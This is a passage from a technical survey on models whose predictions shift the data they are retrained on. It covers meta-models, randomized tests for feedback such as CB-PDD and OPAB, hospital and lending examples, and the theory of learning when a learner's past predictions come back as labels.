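1. They fitted one linear model, f_old, to people's real incomes, and another, f_new, to the same incomes after shuffling them at random among people.
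2. They generated training outcomes as b·x + αŷ plus random noise, with ŷ from f_old. Here b·x is a linear function fitted to the real incomes, and α is the strength of the response.
3. They generated test outcomes by the same formula, with ŷ from f_new.
4. They trained one meta-model with ŷ as a feature and one without it, and measured both models' errors on the test outcomes.

They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on data from f_new.

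In the first experiment, M_Y was not identifiable because f_old was a deterministic linear function almost equal to b·x. Adding ŷ as a feature made the results worse. The meta-model learned (1 + α)ŷ, which fits the training data but makes the outcome depend entirely on the prediction. Without ŷ, it learned (1 + α)b·x, which makes the outcome depend entirely on the features.

Once f_new is deployed, the true average outcome is b·x + αf_new(x). The meta-model with ŷ is off by f_new(x) − b·x for any α, while the one without ŷ is off by only α times that amount. At α = 0.5, leaving out ŷ therefore halves the systematic error.

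The other experiments changed how f_old made its predictions, so that M_Y became identifiable:

| Change to the old model | Test error with ŷ as a feature | Test error without ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| None (not identifiable) | High at every α | Grows with α |
| Random noise with standard deviation 1 added to predictions | Matches the comparison model | Grows with α |
| Squares and products of features added as inputs | Matches the comparison model | Grows with α |
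| Predictions rounded to four distinct values | Matches the comparison model | Grows with α |

The comparison model's error is the lowest that could be expected. Since the simulated noise has a standard deviation of 1, no model's root mean squared error can be below about 1. The failing models' errors are many times larger, so the paper plots the errors on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100.

Further runs, with α fixed at 0.5, tested how much variation the method needs. With about 200,000 examples, even a little noise in the predictions was enough. In another run, the direct effect was a neural network with three hidden units, and adding ŷ began to help once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. With 5,000 examples, the error grew and became less predictable as the new model moved further from the old one. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang therefore recommend using the method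 for small updates and exploring larger changes gradually.

They also tested a meta-model that could represent only linear relations, although the simulated outcomes followed a nonlinear one. Each outcome was replaced by the prediction with probability p and otherwise kept its original value. Including ŷ as an input still usually helped on two census datasets and one credit-scoring dataset, except when p was very small. The prediction was then correlated with the outcome but hardly affected it, and the meta-model fitted the correlation as if it were an effect.

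All these responses were simulated. The experiments show that the method works when its conditions hold and can do harm when they don't, but not how often real data meet those conditions.

### Recording the action between prediction and outcome

Later work looks for variation elsewhere. A prediction often affects the outcome only through someone's action, such as a doctor's choice of treatment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, show how to use this. Past records show how patients fare with and without treatment. To forecast the effect of a new model, the hospital also needs to know how it would change the doctors' choices:

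E[Y | x, new model] = Σ_a E[Y | x, a] · P(a | x, new model)

where a is the action. The hospital can learn the last factor without deploying the model. It shows one doctor the prediction and records the treatment that doctor would choose, while a second doctor, who has not seen the prediction, decides the actual treatment.

Suppose that, among patients with the same features, 40 per cent die without treatment and 10 per cent die with it. Doctors now treat 30 per cent of them, so 31 per cent die. If seeing the new model's prediction led doctors to treat 80 per cent, the expected death rate would fall to 16 per cent.

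This works only if the features and the recorded action together account for the model's whole effect on the outcome. If doctors tend to treat the sickest patients because of symptoms that nobody records, for example, treatment will look less effective than it is. The hospital cannot test this assumption before deployment. The old records must also contain every action that the new model might prompt. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024), which studies support for unemployed people, likewise assumes that a new policy creates no new options.

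Boeken and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated alarm that prompts an action to prevent a bad outcome. The first alarm cuts the share of bad outcomes from about 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. A model retrained on the resulting data would underestimate the risk, as in the example of hospital readmissions. Before anyone deploys the retrained model, the method correctly estimates that deployment would raise the share of bad outcomes by about 47 percentage points.

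### Outside shocks as natural experiments

Exogenous change, which usually makes a response harder to measure, can also supply the missing variation. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study platforms that recommend content on the basis of what people have watched. Viewing x and recommendations u follow

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

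where ξ_t is an outside shock to viewing, such as unexpected news, and g is the effect to be estimated. The other functions describe viewing habits (f), how the platform reacts to viewing (h) and how far it sticks to its earlier recommendations (r). Past viewing is a feature that responds to the platform, so this goes beyond outcome performativity.

To isolate g, an auditor must compare people with the same recent viewing but different recommendations. Such people can exist even if the platform chooses recommendations deterministically, because its choices also depend on earlier recommendations. A shock to viewing two rounds before the outcome changes that round's recommendations, which then affect the next round's. A second shock, one round before the outcome, can bring people with different histories to the same level of viewing. Cheng and colleagues prove that two consecutive shocks are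 enough if they can push viewing to any level and the platform responds sufficiently to viewing. When all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough if the auditor observes people for longer.

The method assumes that the shocks are independent from round to round and that f and g do not change. The shocks are useful only because they disturb the system without changing f and g. A lasting shift in taste would violate these assumptions.

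### The cost of finding out

Randomized predictions need the fewest assumptions, but they can hurt people. According to the lender's table, rating a random tenth of its 8,000 salaried applicants as high-risk would lead to 24 additional defaults. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that regulations currently prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random to see who repays. In medicine, a falsely reassuring prediction could keep a patient from getting treatment.

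However, output overlap does not require randomizing in every direction. A lender deciding whether to drop the surcharge for self-employed applicants only has to waive it for some of them. In the earlier trial, waiving it for 200 people would prevent about 20 defaults, but the lender would lose the surcharges from those 200.

An institution can also randomize access to a model instead of randomizing individual predictions. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends trials that compare hospitals using a model with hospitals that follow their usual procedure. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe such a trial of early warning systems in 73 US schools with roughly 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared harm to children when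 caseworkers had access to a risk tool with harm when they did not. Such trials measure the effect of offering one model. They do not reveal M_Y, so they cannot by themselves predict the effect of a different model.

A small trial would miss the spillover between neighbours described earlier, but past data from a full deployment can capture it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show that if neighbours receive the same predictions, a meta-model trained on such data can learn the total effect without records of who is whose neighbour.

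Past data also lack outcomes for refused applicants. When Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose model affected borrowers' effort to repay, training only on accepted applicants was among the worst approaches they tried.

The easiest step is to record every prediction along with the features and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang report that benchmark datasets rarely include predictions, and without them the meta-model has no ŷ to learn from. If the old model was deterministic, an institution that kept it and its exact inputs can recompute the predictions. If the predictions included random noise that the institution never stored, it cannot recover that noise, even though the noise would have made the effect identifiable.

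## How can one tell which kind of drift is happening?

Data alone may not show whether a model is causing drift. In the coin example, where outcomes respond to the model, retraining from θ = 0 gives slopes of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. Retraining would give the same slopes if nothing responded to the model and the feature's own effect grew through those values for outside reasons.

| Deployed θ | True slope if outcomes respond | True slope with an outside trend only | Share with Y = 1 when X = 1 |
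|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.2625 | 0.2625 | 76.25% |

In every round, both explanations give each combination of feature and outcome the same probability, so more data cannot tell them apart. Recording the predictions doesn't help either, because within a round the prediction depends only on X. Hardt's method of estimating feedback from three successive models gives ε = 0.25 in both cases, although the true value under the outside trend is 0.

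A standard drift detector compares recent data, or a model's recent errors, with earlier ones. It raises the same alarm for drift caused by the learner's own outputs and for classical concept drift, because the data are the same in both cases.

### Breaking the tie

The two explanations differ in what would happen if the learner acted differently. Suppose it keeps θ = 0.25 for a fourth round instead of deploying its latest fit. If outcomes respond to the model, the share stays at 76.25 per cent. If an outside trend is causing the drift and keeps slowing at the same pace, the share rises to about 76.6 per cent. Going back to θ = 0 gives a clearer contrast, because the share falls to 70 per cent in the first case and still rises to about 76.6 per cent in the second.

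Both checks can mislead because they compare one period with another. An outside trend might end just as the learner freezes its model, which would make the drift look like feedback. If people react slowly, feedback can keep shifting the data for several rounds after the freeze, and the drift would then look like an outside trend.

Giving comparable cases different predictions in the same round avoids this problem. If a random half of the cases get predictions from θ = 0 and the rest from θ = 0.4, and outcomes respond to the predictions, the shares when X = 1 are 70 and 80 per cent. An outside trend affects both halves equally.

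Feedback from a model's own outputs can be detected by adding random noise, which can be small, to each prediction and regressing the next prediction for the same item on that noise. Because the noise is independent of any trend, a relation between the two must come from feedback. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), who propose this method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a search engine that features results it predicts to be news. Featured results get more clicks, and if the model treats clicks as a sign of news, its next prediction will be higher.

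If the feedback is linear, the regression slope is the amount by which raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's. With n items, its standard error is about

s / (σ_ν √n)

where σ_ν is the standard deviation of the added noise and s is that of the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's does not explain. With s = 0.5, σ_ν = 0.1 and 100,000 items, the standard error is about 0.016, small enough to detect a slope of 0.05. Halving the noise would require four times as many items. Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a working search engine, to which they had added artificial feedback. It recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the feedback broke the method's assumption that its effect simply adds to the next prediction.

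### A checkerboard of predictions

Predictions can also change which cases arrive. If a lender approves one kind of applicant, more people of that kind may apply. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test for this effect, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD). It replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

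1. Predict by position. CB-PDD divides the range of one feature into intervals of width f and predicts class 1 and class 0 in alternate intervals. After every τ cases, which make up one trial, it swaps the two classes. Plotted against time, the predictions form a checkerboard.
2. Measure the change within each trial. For each class, CB-PDD compares the first w cases of the trial with the last w. It calculates how much the density of correctly predicted cases changed, and does the same for incorrectly predicted ones.
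3. Compare the changes. After T cases, a Mann–Whitney U test checks whether one set of changes tends to be larger than the other. A p-value below α counts as a detection.

The default settings are τ = 1,000, w = 100, T = 100,000 and α = 0.01, which gives 100 trials.

If predicting class 1 attracts more cases of class 1, correctly predicted cases become more common during each trial wherever the pattern currently puts class 1. A steady outside trend does not follow the swaps, so its effects tend to cancel over many trials, but the effects of an outside cycle with the same period as the swaps would not.

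The comparison also works only if the response builds up during the trial. Under outcome performativity, labels can respond to each prediction immediately and then stay the same for the rest of the trial. The trial's first and last cases would then look alike, and CB-PDD could miss the effect.

Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset with confirmed feedback of this kind, so they built a data generator. It places 100 centres per class along a feature ranging from −1 to 1 and gives each a random weight. It produces each case by picking a centre with probability proportional to its weight and drawing a value nearby. If the prediction for that case matches a target set by the user, the centre's weight rises by σ in a self-fulfilling loop or falls by σ in a self-defeating one, so setting σ to 0 removes the feedback.

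Longer trials made detection more likely, because feedback had more time to build up. In the tests with self-defeating loops, CB-PDD detected feedback in 4 per cent of runs at σ = 0.0001, 50 per cent at 0.001 and 100 per cent at 0.01. Without feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but with α = 0.01 a well-calibrated test would raise a false alarm in about 1 per cent of runs for each class.

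The same study also tested two standard detectors that work alongside a model. ADWIN was used to look for changes in the features, while DDM looks for a rising error rate. When the model predicted at random, it caused no drift, and neither detector was reliable. When the model predicted class 1 for every value above 0, DDM never detected the feedback, because the feedback made the model's predictions more accurate. ADWIN detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than CB-PDD, so it may be the better choice for detecting drift, but its alarm does not identify the cause.

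To test both kinds of drift together, Gower-Winter and colleagues moved all the centres to new random positions up to 400 times per run. CB-PDD kept working until the centres moved more than once per trial. Gradual movement had little effect in the main tests, but if a cluster of cases drifts from one interval into the next during a trial, the density changes in both, which can trigger a false alarm or hide real feedback. Shorter trials reduce this risk but give feedback less time to develop.

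Sharing the cases with a deployed model also weakened the test. In one experiment, the detection rate fell from 100 to 58 per cent when a quarter of the cases went to the model that predicts class 1 above 0, and to 4 per cent when half did. Gower-Winter and colleagues explain that this model soon stabilises the data, leaving no drift to detect. Stable data are therefore not evidence that a model has no influence.

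The final experiments used three real datasets with simulated feedback added. CB-PDD detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in the water quality and loan data. It detected none in the credit card data, where only 0.172 per cent of cases are fraudulent.

### How many predictions must be random?

A simpler test is possible when predictions affect only the outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* presents Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), which gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, regardless of its features. Once the outcomes are known, a chi-squared test compares the share of cases with Y = 1 in the two groups. An institution can do this while it is still collecting labels, before it has trained a model.

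Write α₀ and α₁ for the shares with Y = 1 among cases given predictions 0 and 1. The formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

N = χ² · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is the test's cutoff, 3.841 at the 5 per cent significance level.

The lender's self-employed applicants default at 20 per cent when rated low-risk and 30 per cent when rated high-risk. The sum of the two rates is 0.5, so the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.75. The bottom is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. This gives

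N = 3.841 × 0.75/0.02 ≈ 144

*Actions Have Consequences* presents N as the number needed for reliable detection, but the derivation only makes the test statistic equal to the cutoff when the counts are exactly average. By chance, the statistic falls short about half the time. A standard power calculation shows that an 80 per cent chance of detection takes about twice as many cases:

| Default rate if rated low-risk | Default rate if rated high-risk | N from the formula | Needed for an 80% chance |
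|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (self-employed) | 30% | 144 | 293 |
| 5% (salaried) | 8% | 519 | 1,060 |
| 20% (a weaker effect) | 21% | 12,500 | 25,600 |

The same formula shows why going back to an old model is more informative than freezing the current one. In the coin example, detecting the outside trend's next step of 0.3 percentage points would take about 142,000 cases with X = 1 in each round, while detecting the fall from 76.25 to 70 per cent would take about 390.

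*Actions Have Consequences* derives N under three classes of assumptions about how outcomes respond:

- Simple: the outcome depends only on the prediction, so α₀ and α₁ describe everything.
- Model-based: a linear model of the features determines the outcome, and each prediction shifts the features by a set amount before the model is applied. The shares α₀ and α₁ depend on how many cases this moves across the model's boundary.
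- Misclassification-based: every case has a desirable outcome, such as repayment by someone who is able to repay. A correct prediction always leads to it. After a wrong prediction it occurs only with probability γ₀ or γ₁, depending on the class.

The same formula applies to each class once α₀ and α₁ are known. In the misclassification class, α₀ = γ₁(1 − p₀) and α₁ = 1 − γ₀p₀, where p₀ is the share of cases whose desirable outcome is 0. If p₀ is 0.5 and both γ₀ and γ₁ are 0.9, then α₀ is 0.45, α₁ is 0.55, and N is 192.

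For a given budget, some effects are too small to detect. The paper calls the settings where N exceeds the budget "regions of indistinguishability". If the lender can include 100 applicants per group and 20 per cent of those rated low-risk default, the region covers default rates from about 10 to 32 per cent among those rated high-risk. The true rate of 30 per cent lies inside this region, so a negative result would not show that the rating has no effect.

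Most of the paper's tests use simulated responses to predictions, some of them added to real datasets. The exception is a test on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random positions on its pages. The paper treats the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test found an effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000. The result shows that the test can work on randomized records, but since a position on a page is not really a prediction, it doesn't show how often predictions influence outcomes.

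OPAB compares only averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a high-risk rating raised defaults by 10 percentage points among the self-employed, who are 20 per cent of applicants, and lowered them by 2.5 points among everyone else. The overall rate would not change, so the test would not detect either effect. Late or wrongly recorded outcomes can also distort the result, which matters for loans that take years to repay.

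A positive result shows that outcomes respond to predictions, but outside causes may also have contributed to a past drift. Suppose the default rate among self-employed applicants has risen from 20 to 34 per cent since the lender began rating them all high-risk. The lender now rates a random group of them low-risk, and 24 per cent of that group default. Outside causes account for 4 points of the rise, and the high-risk rating accounts for the other 10.

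### The cost of a test and of a wrong diagnosis

*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, recommends finding the root cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain. The hospital readmissions example shows why. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis.

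Suppose a group of patients has a 50 per cent risk of a bad outcome untreated and a 10 per cent risk with treatment, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent. The first model predicts 50 per cent, so everyone gets treatment and 10 per cent have the bad outcome. If the hospital thinks this improvement has nothing to do with the model and retrains on the new data, the new model predicts 10 per cent. Doctors then treat no one, and the rate returns to 50 per cent.

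The opposite mistake is to stop retraining a model because of suspected feedback when the world is changing. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* measured the accuracy lost without retraining, using a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. Left unchanged from 2018 to 2023, the model had an average accuracy of 83.0 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent for one retrained every six months. Pausing retraining for a few months to run a test would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly in that case, though faster drift would increase the loss.

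*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) compares freezing and naive retraining over a longer period with a third option, which is to keep a random holdout set of people who get no risk score and train each new model on that set. Under the paper's assumptions, the total cost of freezing or naive retraining grows at least in proportion to the population N. With a holdout set and suitably frequent updates, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large has about four times the total cost.

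For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that the best size for a holdout set is 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6 per cent. Those women go without the benefit of the score, but the holdout set can also help distinguish drift caused by the score from drift with outside causes. Changes over time in the holdout set's outcomes come from outside causes, while the difference between its outcomes and everyone else's measures the effect of the score. This works only if doctors do not apply what they have learned from the score to patients in the holdout set.

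If the lender tested a surcharge on 1,060 salaried applicants, it would cause about 32 extra defaults, compared with 240 if it imposed the surcharge on all 8,000 without a test.

Randomization is not always worthwhile when the aim is to detect outside drift and the feedback effect is already known. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a readmission model whose predictions influence which patients get follow-up care, then suddenly raised patients' risk. Monitoring that ignored the follow-up care raised an alarm fastest when the whole population changed, partly because deployment had already made the model look less accurate. It was among the slowest in other cases.

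Assigning follow-up care at random sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected patients who did not, because ordinary practice provided more data on those patients. The most powerful method checked whether the model's predictions were too extreme in any subgroup. It worked about as well without randomization, but then it requires records of everything that influences both the choice of care and the outcome.

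## What happens when a learner's old predictions come back as labels?

The tests for feedback compare the outcomes of cases that received different predictions, so they need records of the actual outcomes. In some systems, such as content moderation, the records contain an old prediction instead of the outcome. Some devices also personalise a small model with labels they have already stored, because querying a remote server about every case would be impractical. Labels bought from people can also come from a model. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 33 to 46 per cent of workers pasted in a language model's text instead of writing their own summaries.

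Dmitriev and colleagues presented a theory of the replay setting, in which a learner's past predictions are recorded as labels, at the 2026 Symposium on Discrete Algorithms. Unlike outcome performativity, replay changes only the recorded labels, not the true outcomes.

### What the learner sees

Suppose a platform is training a content filter, and each post has a severity score from 1 to 8. A post breaks the rules (label 1) if its score reaches a cutoff that the learner does not know. Each round has three steps:

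1. The learner commits to a hypothesis ĥ_t, a complete rule for labelling every possible post.
2. A post x_t arrives with a recorded label y_t. This is either the true label f*(x_t) or the label ĥ_i(x_t) that one of the learner's earlier hypotheses gives to the post.
3. The learner updates its hypothesis without knowing which kind of label it saw.

A round counts as a mistake only if the recorded label is correct and the learner predicted the other one:

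y_t ≠ ĥ_t(x_t) and y_t = f*(x_t)

The learner never sees this count. If the filter wrongly lets a post through and the recorded label repeats the error, the mistake is not counted. An adversary that always replays therefore causes no counted mistakes, but it also gives the learner no information about f*. The guarantees below limit errors only in rounds where the true label appears, so the filter may be wrong more often in use.

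The true rule f* belongs to a known class and stays fixed, but the relation between features and labels in the records drifts because the learner accumulates old hypotheses and the mix of true and replayed labels can change. This drift is endogenous, since every false label is one of the learner's own earlier predictions.

Dmitriev and colleagues consider two adversaries. The stochastic adversary draws each post independently from a fixed distribution and chooses only between true and replayed labels. The adaptive adversary also picks the posts, after seeing the learner's past hypotheses. With the stochastic adversary, replay affects only the labels and leaves the data distribution unchanged. Dmitriev and colleagues describe replay in general this way in slides on the paper, but the description isn't strictly true of the adaptive adversary. It can keep sending the posts on which the learner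 is weakest, so the features depend on the learner too.

The learner can't discard the replays, because nothing marks them. But if no earlier hypothesis gives a post the label it arrived with, that label must be true. The rules in the class that fit all the labels known to be true in this way form the reliable version space. A sliding window, the classical remedy for outdated labels, would be a poor choice here because it drops the oldest labels first. The first label is certain to be true, since there is nothing yet to replay, while recent ones may be replays.

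### How a good algorithm gets trapped

There are nine possible rules for the platform: "label 1 from k up" for each k from 1 to 8, and "label 0 for every post". If every recorded label were true, the halving algorithm would make at most three mistakes in learning the right one. It predicts the label that most of the remaining rules give, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

With replay, the same algorithm can go wrong after one update:

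1. Five of the nine rules give label 1 to a score of 5, but only four give it to a score of 4. The learner predicts 1 from 5 up.
2. The adversary shows a post with score 4 and label 1. This is the first round, so the label is true. Only the cutoffs from 1 to 4 remain.
3. Three of these four give label 1 to a score of 3. The learner now predicts 1 from 3 up.

The learner has now predicted both labels for a score of 3, 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. Both labels are still possible, since the true label is 0 if the cutoff is 4 and 1 if the cutoff is lower. From the third round on, the adversary can keep sending posts with a score of 3 forever, each with the label opposite to the learner's prediction. Each label could be a replay, so the learner learns nothing about the cutoff from any of them.

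Suppose this goes on for 100 rounds, and 60 of the recorded labels are 1. If the true cutoff is 3 or lower, the learner has made 60 true mistakes, and if it is 4, the learner has made 40. Whatever the split, one of the two counts is at least half the number of rounds. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out the whole sequence beforehand and choose the cutoff that is worse for the learner at the start.

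Dmitriev and colleagues say a case is in the "trap region" if the learner's past hypotheses have given it both labels and the reliable version space still allows both. If the region contains any case by the halfway point of T rounds, an adaptive adversary can force at least T/4 true mistakes. The learner must therefore keep the region empty if its share of mistakes is to fall towards zero.

### Moving only as far as the evidence requires

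A more cautious learner avoids this problem. It starts by predicting 0 for every post and lowers its cutoff only when a post it would label 0 arrives with label 1. The new cutoff is exactly that post's score. For example, after seeing a score of 4 with label 1, it predicts 1 for scores of 4 and above and still predicts 0 for a score of 3.

This learner's cutoff never rises. If its current hypothesis labels a post 0, all its earlier hypotheses did too, so a label of 1 on that post cannot be a replay. The learner therefore updates only on true labels and never predicts 1 wrongly. It can err only by predicting 0 for a post that breaks the rules, and each such mistake lowers the cutoff by at least one, so it makes at most 8 mistakes. An adversary can force all 8 by showing true labels for the scores from 8 down to 1, in that order.

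That worst case contains no replays. Replays do not mislead the cautious learner, but its caution makes it learn more slowly. With 1,000 possible scores, it may make 1,000 mistakes, whereas halving makes at most 9 when every label is true.

### From cutoffs to other classes

To generalise this strategy, Dmitriev and colleagues treat each rule as the set of cases it labels 1. The closure of a group of cases is the intersection of all the rules in the class that contain the group, so it consists of the cases that must have label 1 if the whole group does. For the platform, the closure of a score of 4 is every score of 4 or more.

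The closure algorithm starts with the intersection of all rules in the class. When it sees label 1 on a case it labels 0, it adds that case to its current set and takes the closure. It predicts 1 only where the labels it can be certain of rule out 0, so it never creates a trap.

A class is intersection-closed if the intersection of any of its rules also belongs to the class. The boxes from drift-tracking theory are an example if the class includes the empty box, because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. For an intersection-closed class, the closure algorithm always predicts with a rule from the class.

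The number of mistakes depends on how long a chain of small steps the class allows. The Threshold dimension measures this length. It is the largest k for which some k cases can be ordered so that one rule in the class assigns the label 1 to none of them, another to only the first, another to only the first two, and so on up to all k. For the platform, it is 8, with the scores ordered 8, 7, …, 1. Each mistake moves the closure algorithm at least one step along such a chain.

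The learner may start from any rule f, and label 1 then means "differs from f". If the class is not intersection-closed, the learner adds the missing intersections. The Extended Threshold dimension is the smallest Threshold dimension the learner can achieve in this way by choosing f.

For the platform, starting in the middle reduces the dimension from 8 to 4. The learner first predicts 1 for 5 and above, then moves its boundary only as far as each label it can be certain of requires. The boundary never needs to reverse direction, so the learner makes at most four mistakes. The halving learner started with the same rule but fell into the trap because it moved its boundary to 3 when the evidence supported moving it only to 4.

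### The price of replay

The Extended Threshold dimension is an upper bound on the number of mistakes that the closure algorithm, with the best starting rule, makes against any adaptive adversary. Dmitriev and colleagues also prove that an adaptive adversary can force every learner to make a number of mistakes on the order of this dimension. The adversary presents the cases of the longest chain in turn, each with label 1. A learner that waits for evidence gets each one wrong. If a learner instead predicts 1 on a later case in advance, it has then given that case both labels while both are possible, which creates a trap.

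The classical counterpart is the Littlestone dimension, which gives the best possible mistake bound against an adaptive adversary when every label is true. In the table, L is the Littlestone dimension, d the VC dimension, ThD the Threshold dimension and ExThD the Extended Threshold dimension. The table omits constant factors.

| Class | All labels true, adaptive adversary | Replay, adaptive adversary | Replay, stochastic adversary |
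|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs on N scores | log N | N | min(N, log T) |
| Intersection-closed | L | ThD | Between min(ThD, log T) and min(ThD, d log T) |
| Any class | L | ExThD | At least min(ExThD, log T) |

The Threshold dimension of a class is finite exactly when its Littlestone dimension is, and each is at least on the order of the logarithm of the other. Replay can therefore make an intersection-closed class exponentially slower to learn, as it does with cutoffs, but it cannot make a learnable one unlearnable.

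For other classes, replay can greatly increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a class contains every rule that labels one of 2N cases 1 and the rest 0, or one case 0 and the rest 1. If every label is true, a learner can find the rule after at most three mistakes, however large N is. With replay, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to N. The learner's starting rule, whatever it is, gives the same label to at least half of the cases. The true rule may give the opposite label to all but one of these, and a learner that avoids traps has to see them almost one by one.

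With only the second kind of rule, where a single case has label 0, the number of mistakes depends on the learner's initial predictions. A learner that starts by predicting 1 everywhere makes at most one mistake, because the first 0 it sees identifies the rule, but one that starts by predicting 0 everywhere may make about as many mistakes as there are cases.

Finding the best starting rule may take exponential time. For classes of VC dimension 1, such as cutoffs, Dmitriev and colleagues show that any rule from the class is a good enough start, up to a constant factor.

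### Learners that must stay within their class

The closure algorithm may predict with an intersection that is not a rule in the class. Some systems cannot do this, for instance because their software accepts only one form of rule. A learner that always predicts with a rule from the class is called proper. When every label is true, a proper learner can learn any finite class with a finite number of mistakes. With replay, it can do so only if some choice of starting rule makes the class intersection-closed. Otherwise, the adversary can force every proper learner to make mistakes in proportion to T.

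Suppose that posts break the rules when their scores fall within either of two ranges, and the learner starts by predicting 0 everywhere. It then receives scores of 2, 5 and 8 with label 1. To cover all three scores with two ranges, one range must include at least two of them and every score in between, so the learner has to predict 1 for either 3 and 4 or 6 and 7. It previously predicted 0 for those scores, and their true labels are still unknown, so it has created a trap.

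An improper learner can label just 2, 5 and 8 as violations and wait for more evidence. It makes at most 9 mistakes here, one more than the number of scores. For large domains, this bound is still far higher than the classical one, which grows with the logarithm of the number of scores.

### When cases arrive at random

The bounds improve greatly if the adversary cannot choose the cases. The cautious learner on the platform makes a mistake only when a post breaks the rules and has a lower score than every violation it has seen with a true label. In the worst case, every post is a violation and every label is true. The chance that the newest of t independent posts has a strictly lower score than all the others is at most 1/t. Adding this up over T rounds gives an expected number of mistakes of at most

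1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 posts and 14.4 for a million, even if there are infinitely many possible scores. No learner can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Dmitriev and colleagues prove this with a distribution in which each lower score is a third as common as the one above it, so that new lows go on appearing, but ever more rarely.

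For any intersection-closed class, the closure algorithm's error after t examples is at most of order d/t, like the noise-free estimation error in classical drift tracking. Summed over T rounds, this gives a bound of order d log T, the same as without replay. Replayed labels therefore need not increase the algorithm's worst-case error when features are independent of the learner.

The approach also works for some classes whose VC and Threshold dimensions are both infinite. For example, if the rule can be any convex region of a plane, the closure algorithm predicts 1 inside the smallest convex region containing the violations it has seen (their convex hull). When cases have a bounded density, it makes on the order of T^(1/3) mistakes, and no learner can improve on that exponent. In n dimensions the exponent is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so the share of mistakes tends to zero, but more slowly for larger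 n.

A trap also does less harm when cases arrive at random. The adversary can exploit it only when a trapped case arrives, so the number of mistakes is proportional to T times the probability of that case.

### When whole outputs come back

A language model's output can return as a complete training example when someone publishes it and a developer later collects it from the web. The inputs then depend on the learner, so P(X) can change even if the supply of real text is steady. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an audit that used detection software to estimate the share of AI-written text on Medium and Quora, which rose from about 2 per cent in early 2022 to 37–39 per cent in October 2024.

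*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) extends a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In the original game, an adversary secretly picks a language, defined as an infinite set of strings, from a known class. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, and after each one the generator outputs a string of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some round on, all its outputs are new and belong to the language. With replay, the adversary may also show the generator any of the generator's past outputs, including wrong ones.

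Racca and colleagues examine four guarantees:

- Uniform generation: the same number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the class.
- Non-uniform generation: the number may depend on the language.
- Generation in the limit: the time needed may also depend on the order of the examples, which eventually include every string in the language.
- Proper generation in the limit: the generator outputs a whole language from the class in each round, and eventually only languages contained in the true one. The adversary may replay any string from any language it has output.

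The table shows whether everything possible without replay remains possible with it. A class is countable if its languages can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on.

| Guarantee | Finite class | Countable class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Non-uniform | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
| In the limit | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
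| Proper, in the limit | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Uniform generation is still possible because the number of examples the generator needs is known in advance. The generator can repeat the first example, which is certain to be genuine, until it has seen enough different strings. This repetition adds nothing false to the data, so the generator needs no more examples than it would without feedback.

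Non-uniform generation fails because the examples do not determine how long the generator must wait. Suppose one language is the positive integers and the others are "all integers up to n", for each n. Suppose also that the generator needs five examples for the positive integers, and the adversary shows 1 to 5. The generator must now output new positive integers, such as 6, and the adversary replays each one. If the true language is "all integers up to 5", all these outputs are wrong, but the generator receives the same examples. Its guarantee for that language must also take effect after some fixed number of distinct examples, which the replays eventually supply. The generator must then output new integers that are both positive and at most 5, but 1 to 5 have already been shown.

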